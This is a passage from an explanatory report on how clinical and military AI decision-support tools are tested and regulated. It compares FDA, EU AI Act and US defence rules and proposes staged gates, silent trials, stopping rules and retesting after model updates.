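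The device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge, analysis, communication and safety, comparable to a doctor's board exams. It would then undergo "clinical confirmation", comparable to supervised practice. The manufacturer might run the device on past patients' data, put it through a silent trial, have clinicians judge its answers on real cases, or conduct a randomized trial. The manufacturer would test the finished product, not just the underlying model. That would catch problems such as Penda's slow replies and repeated red alerts, which came from the tool built around the model.

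The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. With the same supervision, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Silent trials would be one of several options, so a manufacturer could bring a device to market without one.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for falling performance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA has offered this kind of exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to use it. The exchange would work best for errors that show up quickly in the records, but benchmarks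 would not detect, for example, that nurses had stopped reading the alerts.

Monitoring also raises the question of who holds the data. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes periodic revalidation in which hospitals would not see the manufacturer's code and the manufacturer would not see patients' records. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

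A manufacturer must get a new clearance if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated applications by getting the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test them. Such a plan is harder to write when another company supplies the underlying model and decides when to update it.

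### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires testing of systems it classes as "high-risk". Before release, the provider, usually the developer, must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. Setting the thresholds in advance should prevent what happened with ACAS Xa in Europe, where the working groups relaxed a criterion after the system failed it.

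The Act does not specify which metrics or thresholds providers must use. A provider of a sepsis alert could choose the AUC and set a threshold of 0.75, and the test would not measure how many alerts came after the doctor had already acted. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but this helps a hospital only if the instructions also explain how the provider defined sepsis.

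Technical standards should eventually fill in these details, but they weren't ready in time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the final text appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

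Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- From **2 December 2027**, the rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems. The Act's list of these includes systems for emergency patient triage.
- From **2 August 2028**, they apply to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

As of December 2026, the Act's testing duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. This gives developers an incentive to release systems before the duties begin and change them little afterwards, even though the software ought to improve.

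### Trying a system on real people in Europe

The Act also lets providers test stand-alone high-risk systems in real conditions before release. Under the 2024 text, a provider that chooses to do so must get the national authority's approval for a test plan, register the test, appoint qualified people to oversee it and, in most cases, obtain informed consent from participants. Participants can withdraw at any time. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and recommendations.

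A silent trial easily meets that last condition because nobody sees the advice. In early live use, a nurse can disregard a recommendation to give a drug but cannot reverse the dose once the patient has had it, so the safeguard depends on somebody noticing the error before the drug is given.

The time limit suits early live use better than field validation. At the Kenyan trial's pace, enrolling enough patients to detect a 13% reduction in treatment failures would take about three years. A provider could run a study of that length after release, but the Act does not require one.

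Most clinical decision support in Europe also falls under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which already applies. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions usually needs review by a "notified body", an outside organization authorized to assess products. Software that needs this review also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The manufacturer must provide a clinical evaluation, but for most software this can draw on existing data and published studies. New clinical investigations are normally required only for implants and devices in the highest risk class.

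The two laws are meant to work through a single assessment, so a manufacturer can combine the documents and the notified body checks both sets of requirements. Device law mainly requires evidence of clinical safety and performance, while the AI Act adds duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Manufacturers complain of duplication. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists a relief mechanism for particular sectors and a special rule for machinery among the amendments. In December 2025 the Commission proposed going further for medical devices by moving them to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly.

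### Independent testers in the US military

The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The United States has its own law for testing military equipment, which has stricter independence requirements than either set of civilian rules.

American defence law distinguishes developmental testing from operational testing. In developmental testing, the programme's managers and contractors check whether a system meets its technical specification. In operational testing, independent testers check whether ordinary troops can do their jobs with it. The National Academies trace operational testing to 1971, when Congress required the Pentagon to report operational test results and the Pentagon told each service to assign the testing to commands independent of the developers. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee this testing.

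The U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The director must approve the plan in writing. The contractor's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do in combat. An assessment based only on computer models, simulation or documents does not count, so a safety argument like the one for ACAS Xa would not be enough by itself.

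A major weapon programme may not go beyond "low-rate initial production" until this testing is complete and the director has reported to Congress. The U.S. Code describes that stage as making the minimum number of units needed to supply the tests, set up a production line and allow an orderly increase in output.

The law is less strict about results. The director must report whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the system is effective and suitable, but an unfavorable report doesn't legally block production. The department can also put a system into use before the production decision, in which case the report follows "as soon as practicable". The testers also don't have to compare the new system with the old one, although a 2017 provision reproduced in the U.S. Code allows the services to report such a comparison if the data are available without further testing. An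 operational test is therefore closer to a very realistic scenario test with users than to field validation.

### Military decision support and the production gate

Congress wrote these rules for tanks and aircraft. The production gate applies to major programmes that acquire a weapon system, and software that helps a commander choose between plans may not be part of such a programme. The gate also depends on the first few items being made in a separate step from the rest, but once software works on one computer, the department can copy it to thousands at almost no cost.

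For certain weapons, the U.S. Code requires new survivability or lethality tests before an improved version goes into full production. These tests measure whether a vehicle survives a hit or a missile destroys its target, so they would not detect that an updated language model had started giving worse advice.

The Pentagon has tried to cover AI through policy. A manual issued in December 2024 sets out how to run operational tests of AI-enabled systems. But a manual is easier to change than a law, and policy since then has favoured speed. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software acquisition pathway the preferred route for developing software. Programmes on that pathway are not major programmes by default, so they can avoid the production gate. They still need a test strategy and regular assessments by users.

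In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. One of the strategy's projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. Thirty days is long enough to compare a new model with the previous one on stored scenarios, but hardly enough to plan, run and analyse a field test with typical users.

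The office that oversees the Pentagon's operational testing has shrunk. In May 2025, the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered it to drop functions that the law does not require and cut its staff to 30 civilian posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians.

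*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, GAO, examines the effects. The office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per post still rose from 3.0 to about 3.8.

Staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and that this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier". Their office had just lost half its posts, which may have influenced their views. GAO also found that some processes had become simpler, but it concluded that the office had less capacity for oversight. The law still requires independent testing, but fewer people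 now check whether the tests are good enough.

### The three regimes compared

The table covers software subject to each regime's main rules. The AI Act entries describe duties that begin in 2027 and 2028.

| | US medical devices (510(k) route) | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | US defence (major weapon programmes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence check | Verification against the specification | Technical documentation and risk management | Part of developmental testing |
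| Scenario test or accuracy on past data | Usual, but some devices rely on similarity to a predicate | Compulsory, against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Developmental testing, then a compulsory field test with typical users |
| Silent trial | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Early live use | Not compulsory | Optional before release, under an approved plan | Not compulsory |
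| Field validation against a comparison | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Monitoring after release | Reports of serious harm and malfunctions | Monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents | Set mainly by department policy |
| Who runs the tests | Manufacturer; the FDA reviews the evidence | Provider; a notified body also reviews most medical software | Contractor and programme office, then independent military testers |
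| What triggers a retest | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | A substantial modification that the original assessment did not cover | For some weapons, a product improvement; no general statutory trigger for software updates |
| Decision support outside these rules | Non-urgent advice to professionals that meets the four conditions | Systems that are not high-risk, and purely military ones | Software outside a major weapon programme |

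## What each stage should have to show before the next begins

None of the three legal regimes requires a silent trial or a comparison of outcomes, so hospitals and other buyers must decide for themselves how much evidence to demand at each stage. Published guidance offers little help. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (López Medina, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting clinical AI and found that only 11.4% required thorough validation that matched the system's intended use. Most were reporting guidelines, which specify what to report about a study but not what result would justify the next one.

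### Watching a few users first

In *DECIDE-AI*, Vasey, Clifton and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should study a small number of users in a real clinic before anyone runs a large trial. They later wrote a reporting guideline for such studies.

They point out that people won't follow every recommendation, so testers need to know how the advice changes decisions before they pay for a large trial. Going straight from computer tests to a large trial would expose many patients to an unknown risk, which the group calls "ethically unacceptable". Designers also need to revise the system several times, and a change halfway through a large trial can invalidate its result. Planners also need facts they can get only from live use, such as the likely size of the effect and the best moment to show the advice. The planners of the Kenyan trial, for example, hoped treatment failures would halve,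 but reviewers later found that clinicians had fully followed only about one red alert in five.

A small study can give false reassurance, as Penda's check of 100 early cases did. A fault that affects one visit in 20 has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 100 visits, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 10% chance. Small studies are still worth running because they can catch common faults, which are often easy to fix, as Penda found with the timing of its alerts.

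### A silent trial at every site

In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues want evidence from the place where a tool will run. They belong to CANAIRI, an international group that is writing guidance on silent trials. These trials let a hospital measure accuracy, choose an alarm threshold, test the workflow and check whether the tool works equally well for different groups of patients. Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* describes plans to widen them to cover human factors, law and costs. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, says there that the silent trial has been an "algorithm graveyard" at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children.

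The revised Epic sepsis model, which needed very different thresholds at different health systems, is a good argument for testing locally. But a small hospital may have no statistician and too few patients. To measure the share of cases that a model catches, s, to within a margin d either way, a hospital needs about this many patients who have the condition:

n = 3.84 × s(1 − s) / d²

If the model catches about 80% of cases and a margin of error of 10 percentage points is acceptable, the test needs 62 cases. A hospital with 100 emergency visits a day, 2.9% of them by patients with sepsis, would collect that many sepsis cases in three weeks. For a condition that affects one emergency patient in 1,000, it would need 20 months.

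Each stage should have to cover a set number of cases, rather than run for a set number of weeks, before the next begins. Published trials vary a good deal in length. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial covering 1,052 admissions at a children's hospital. The system in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, which looks for side effects of treatment in clinical notes, ran silently for three months on 884 notes and was less accurate than on past data.

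Hospitals could also share the work. The first few sites could measure accuracy thoroughly, and later ones could check only that the data feed works, that their patients are similar and that staff could handle the number of alerts. A small hospital could manage these checks, though they are less than CANAIRI wants.

### Outcome trials and changing software

In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue that AI advice is a treatment in the same sense as a drug, so hospitals need to know the effects of using it. *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare*, a 2022 review, found that published guidance describes randomized trials as ideal but not always feasible.

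Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, think that conventional trials, which often take several years, are too slow for software that keeps changing. They recommend pragmatic trials, which take place in routine care, and adaptive platform trials, which researchers can change partway through according to rules set beforehand. Researchers add a new version of the software to the trial as a new group and drop an old one. If the tool seems to harm one kind of patient, they stop using it for those patients and continue with the rest.

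One of their main examples is weak. They say Epic's first sepsis model declined over time and caught only 7% of cases. The 2021 Michigan study did not measure a decline, and it found that the model caught a third of cases. The 7% matches the share of sepsis patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics.

Trials can also be fairly quick. *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* examined 65 trials of prediction tools published up to October 2020 and found a median duration of 12 months. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months because the clinics were busy and the outcome took only two weeks to measure. Enrolling enough participants is the bigger obstacle. The median trial in that review had 435, only enough to reliably detect a fall in bad outcomes from 20% to about 10%.

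Adding versions makes the sample size problem worse, because each new version starts with no patients. Detecting a 50% drop in failures in Kenya required 2,300 patients per group before allowing for clustering, so testing four versions separately would require 9,200 patients plus a control group. Joshi and colleagues favour adaptive designs but concede that these may not keep up with AI.

A better solution may be to test a policy for using and updating the tool instead of a single version. The trial would randomly assign some clinics to use the tool, with updates under fixed rules, and others to work without it. An update would not invalidate the trial, because every version would count towards the same comparison. The result would be an average across versions, so it could obscure one bad version among several good ones, but the hospital would learn whether its way of using the tool helps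 patients.

### Releasing earlier and watching closely

The main argument for earlier release is that delay can harm patients. Fosset and colleagues would let a low-risk model with stable behaviour and good external validation go straight from a workflow study to monitored use. They would require trials for new or high-risk models.

Monitoring without a comparison group can't show what the model caused. Experience with monitoring is also limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 empirical studies of how clinical AI fares after development, and only some of these studies monitored systems in live use. Monitoring was more useful when a warning led to a defined response.

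An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. A health system treats 100,000 patients a year for a condition that kills 2% of them. A new tool has a 60% chance of preventing 300 of those 2,000 deaths each year and a 40% chance of causing 300 more.

- **Release to everyone:** the tool saves 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 300 = 60 lives a year on average, or 600 over ten years.
- **Run a one-year randomized trial first:** half the patients get the tool, so it saves 30 lives on average in that year. The health system then keeps a good tool and drops a bad one, which saves 0.6 × 300 = 180 lives a year on average for nine years. The total is 1,650.

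The trial leads to 30 more deaths in its first year but saves far more lives later. Immediate release would be better only if the tool had more than a 95% chance of helping. If the tool would be obsolete after two years instead of ten, that threshold would fall to 75%. The example assumes that the trial gives the right answer and that nobody would recognize a harmful tool without one. Under these assumptions, the case for early release is strongest for tools that almost certainly help or will soon be obsolete.

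### Conditions to write down in advance

Before each stage, testers should record the intended use, the comparison, the pass mark, the patient groups they will check separately and the rule for stopping early.

A model's intended use determines which evidence counts. Joshi and colleagues describe a model that looks for heart disease in electrocardiograms. These are far cheaper than heart ultrasounds and ten times as common, but researchers can check the model's answers only in patients who had both tests. The results apply if a hospital uses the model to avoid unnecessary ultrasounds among patients whose doctors have ordered one. They may not apply if the hospital uses it to find missed disease in everyone who has an electrocardiogram, because the disease is probably rarer in that larger group.

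Testers should compare the tool with what people do without it, and they can set the pass mark by putting current practice through the same test. MYCIN's builders instead chose a standard that Stanford's own specialists could not meet. The result's whole uncertainty range should be above the pass mark, or a small, imprecise study could pass by luck. Each important subgroup needs enough cases for a separate result. Toronto's six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls, for example, were too few.

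A stopping rule can be simple. Suppose a hospital can tolerate seriously wrong advice in 0.5% of cases during early live use. It plans to include 200 patients and will stop at the third serious error. This rule has about an 8% chance of stopping a tool with a serious error rate of 0.5%, and about a 94% chance of stopping one with a rate of 3%.

Testers also need to decide what happens after a failure. If they allow unlimited repairs and retries, a bad system with a 5% chance of passing on each attempt has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts. Each new attempt should therefore use new cases, as the second Toronto trial did. If the pass mark turns out to be wrong, testers should explain publicly why they are changing it and use new cases for the next attempt.

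Fosset and colleagues would give oversight of a deployed model to a clinician, an engineer, a statistician, a regulatory specialist, and a patient or community representative. That covers the necessary skills, but all five could depend on the hospital or company that wants the tool to succeed. Local approval may be enough for a silent trial, because the risk is low. Bramley and colleagues report that hospital governance teams could approve their chest X-ray trial as a service evaluation because it did not change anyone's care. But the decision to adopt a tool widely should belong to people who neither built it nor chose to buy it. This goes further than Fosset and colleagues' proposal, though American law already applies a similar principle to weapons.

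### Gate by gate

The second column of the table contains requirements from published guidance. The third contains conditions inferred from the cases in medicine and aviation.

| To begin | Published guidance | Inferred from the cases | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario test | Stated intended use and users | No unexplained gaps or contradictions in the rules or safety case | Rewrite the specification |
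| Silent trial | Accuracy on data from other places and periods; a fixed version of the model | A small test with local files in their actual format | Return to development |
| Early live use | Accuracy, timing, alert numbers and subgroups checked on live data; tests with unusual inputs | In scenarios, users do better with the tool than without it | Repair, then repeat on new cases |
| Field validation | Study of usability, refusals and errors with a few users | The advice changes enough decisions for the planned trial to detect a benefit | Redesign, then repeat early live use |
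| General use | Acceptable effect on patients against a concurrent comparison | If no feasible trial is large enough, a written reason and a limited release | Withdraw, or restrict to uses with a demonstrated benefit |
| Continued service | Performance within preset limits | A previous version or manual procedure that staff can return to | Suspend and investigate |

Several 2026 reviews describe parts of this sequence. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends freezing the model before a silent trial and counting how often it is run on patients it was not designed for. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires developers to document tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before live use. It also expects the ethics board to insist on bias checks at the silent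 stage.

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, describes the later stages in most detail. A pilot should record why staff reject advice and whether the model changes decisions as intended. An impact study should then measure outcomes that matter to patients. Once the system is in service, the hospital should suspend it if the necessary data are missing or its performance falls outside preset limits.

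These are expert recommendations, and nobody appears to have compared hospitals that follow such a sequence with hospitals that don't. The inferred conditions are based on even less evidence, in some cases a single failure. Those that take little effort are worth adopting first. Looking at a few PNG files would probably have exposed the Toronto fault in an afternoon, and Joshi and colleagues also think comparing the two sets of data before the silent trial could have saved time.

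### A staged plan for computer security

De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, designed a similar sequence for teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks. An AI model writes searches of the security records, and a separate program, the "broker", checks each one against rules on access, time range and cost before running it. Human analysts then interpret the results.

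The plan has five stages. The team starts with invented data and then tests the broker away from live systems. It then runs a pilot on limited live data before moving to controlled everyday use. In the last stage, AI agents may propose changes to the system's own code, subject to human review. A review board decides on the main transitions between stages. Reasons to stop include missing audit records, excessive access rights, unstable costs and no way to return to the previous version.

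De La Cruz and colleagues call the pilot "shadow mode", but analysts use the results and comment on their usefulness, which in medicine would be called early live use. A hospital that copied the plan because of the label would skip the silent trial. The table of stages lists types of evidence, such as timing data and notes on false alarms, but gives no pass marks. The plan is a design, and De La Cruz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it works in everyday operations.

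Its best feature is that it limits what the AI may do. The searches are read-only, so a bad one can expose private data, run up costs or mislead an analyst, but it can't shut anything down. Disabling an account or disconnecting a computer needs separate approval rules because a mistake would do more damage.

### Matching the tests to the harm

Hospitals could adopt the same principle and demand more evidence where errors are severe or hard to undo. The rule for clean runs gives a rough idea of how much more. Let H be the tolerable rate of irreversible harm per use, a the chance that a user follows bad advice, and u the chance that nobody corrects the mistake in time. The tolerable rate of bad advice is H / (a × u), so the number of clean test cases needed is

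n = 3 × a × u / H

Suppose H is one in 10,000 and users follow half of the bad advice. The test needs 7,500 clean cases if staff fail to correct half of the resulting mistakes in time, but only 150 if they fail to correct 1%. A wrong prediction of how long a child will stay in hospital is close to the second example, because staff can usually rearrange a bed the next day. Wrong advice to give a clot-dissolving drug is closer to the first, because nobody can undo a brain bleed the drug causes.

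The Kano study gives reason to doubt that a person will catch the errors, so a developer who claims a low a or u should have to measure it with the intended users. Doing nothing can also have irreversible consequences. A sepsis model that issues no alert may contribute to a death without ever recommending anything harmful.

The number of users matters as well. A chatbot that causes one needless doctor's appointment per 100 conversations does little harm to each person, but at a million conversations a day it would cause 10,000. Even low-risk tools should therefore go through a short silent trial if their output can be hidden, because such a trial takes few resources and is harmless. The amount of testing after that should depend on the possible harm.

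A trial of outcomes may be impossible for the most severe and rarest harms, such as aircraft collisions. The evidence then has to come from simulation. Before the next stage begins, testers should have to check the simulation against recorded events and report where the two differ.

### When the underlying model is replaced

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that hospitals consider retesting after any change to the model, its instructions, its sources of knowledge, its screens or its permissions. This list is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much testing to repeat. Fosset and colleagues would allow minor recalibration during a trial, but not a major change of design. They wrote their framework for models that predict risks, and consider it necessary but insufficient for language models.

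How much of the old evidence survives depends on its subject. Studies of the patients, the data feed and the clinic's routine remain useful when a new language model replaces an old one. Accuracy results do not carry over automatically, but there is a way to reuse some of them. The new model can give dangerous advice only where the old one also did or where the two differ in an important way, so

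new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of important differences

If the two models give equivalent advice on 3,000 stored cases, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of important differences. The new model's failure rate is then at most about 0.1 percentage points higher than the old one's, provided the stored cases resemble those in real use. Language models will usually differ on some cases. If they differ on 150 of the 3,000, experts can concentrate on those.

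Evidence about users is more fragile. Suppose the old model makes five errors per 100 cases, and experienced nurses have learned to catch four of them. A new model makes only three errors, but in places the nurses don't expect, so they catch only one. Two errors now get through instead of one, even though the new model is more accurate. The new model might also write more persuasively, which could lead staff to accept advice they would previously have questioned. Testers can't discover either effect without involving users in the tests.

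Evidence about outcomes remains valid only if both the advice and the way people respond to it stay much the same. The table gives reasonable starting points for retesting, inferred from these arguments.

| Change | Return to |
|---|---|
| Alarm threshold or recalibration | Silent trial |
| Screen layout, wording or timing of the advice | Scenario test with users |
| New type of patient, or a new hospital | External validation, then a silent trial |
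| New underlying language model | Scenario test, then shorter versions of the later stages |
| Permission to act without a person's approval | The beginning, since it is no longer decision support |

Buyers should also secure access to the old version until the new one has passed. If a supplier switches off the old version before then, the hospital must use an untested model or none. De La Cruz and colleagues treat being unable to return to an earlier version as a reason to stop, and hospitals could put the same condition in their contracts.

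### An update that returns to the silent trial

Fosset and colleagues describe an update to a hypothetical sepsis model. Three months after launch, the oversight team finds that the model's risk estimates have become unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The software stops showing alerts for that age group, and doctors return to usual care. Engineers discover that a change in working routines has altered when the data arrive. They recalibrate the model, adjusting its scores to match the actual risk, and confirm that the adjustment is within preset limits. Version 1.1 then has to pass fairness checks and a seven-day silent test before it replaces version 1.0.

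The silent trial is the right place to resume. The alerts will look the same as before, so most of what the hospital knows about its users still applies. The fault came from the timing of live data, which stored records might not reproduce. Pausing the alerts also improves the test, because version 1.0 can't influence the treatment of the older patients in the test of version 1.1.

Seven days is probably too short, though. Suppose the hospital sees 30 patients aged 70 or over each day and 5% of them have sepsis. A week would then give about ten cases. If version 1.1 caught eight of them, the true share of cases it catches could be from 44% to 97%. Collecting 62 cases would take about six weeks.

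The team can learn more from those weeks by running both versions silently on the same patients. The results for the 62 with sepsis might be:

| | Version 1.1 catches | Version 1.1 misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0 catches** | 38 | 2 |
| **Version 1.0 misses** | 12 | 10 |

Version 1.1 catches 50 cases and version 1.0 catches 40. Only the 14 patients on whom they disagree help show which is better. Version 1.1 catches 12 of them and version 1.0 catches the other 2. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time.

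Doing better than a faulty version isn't enough, so the team also needs a fixed pass mark. Suppose the team decided beforehand that the whole uncertainty range must be above 65% and that the model may flag no more than eight older patients a day. The range for 50 out of 62 is roughly 69% to 89%. If version 1.1 wrongly flags 20% of the older patients without sepsis, it produces about seven flags a day in total. It then meets both requirements, and the hospital can turn the alerts back on in one or two wards before the rest.

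If the system had flagged 15 patients a day, the team would have had to raise the threshold and repeat the silent trial on new patients, or test whether a small group of nurses would still respond to the alerts. Until one of those tests succeeded, older patients would keep receiving usual care without alerts.
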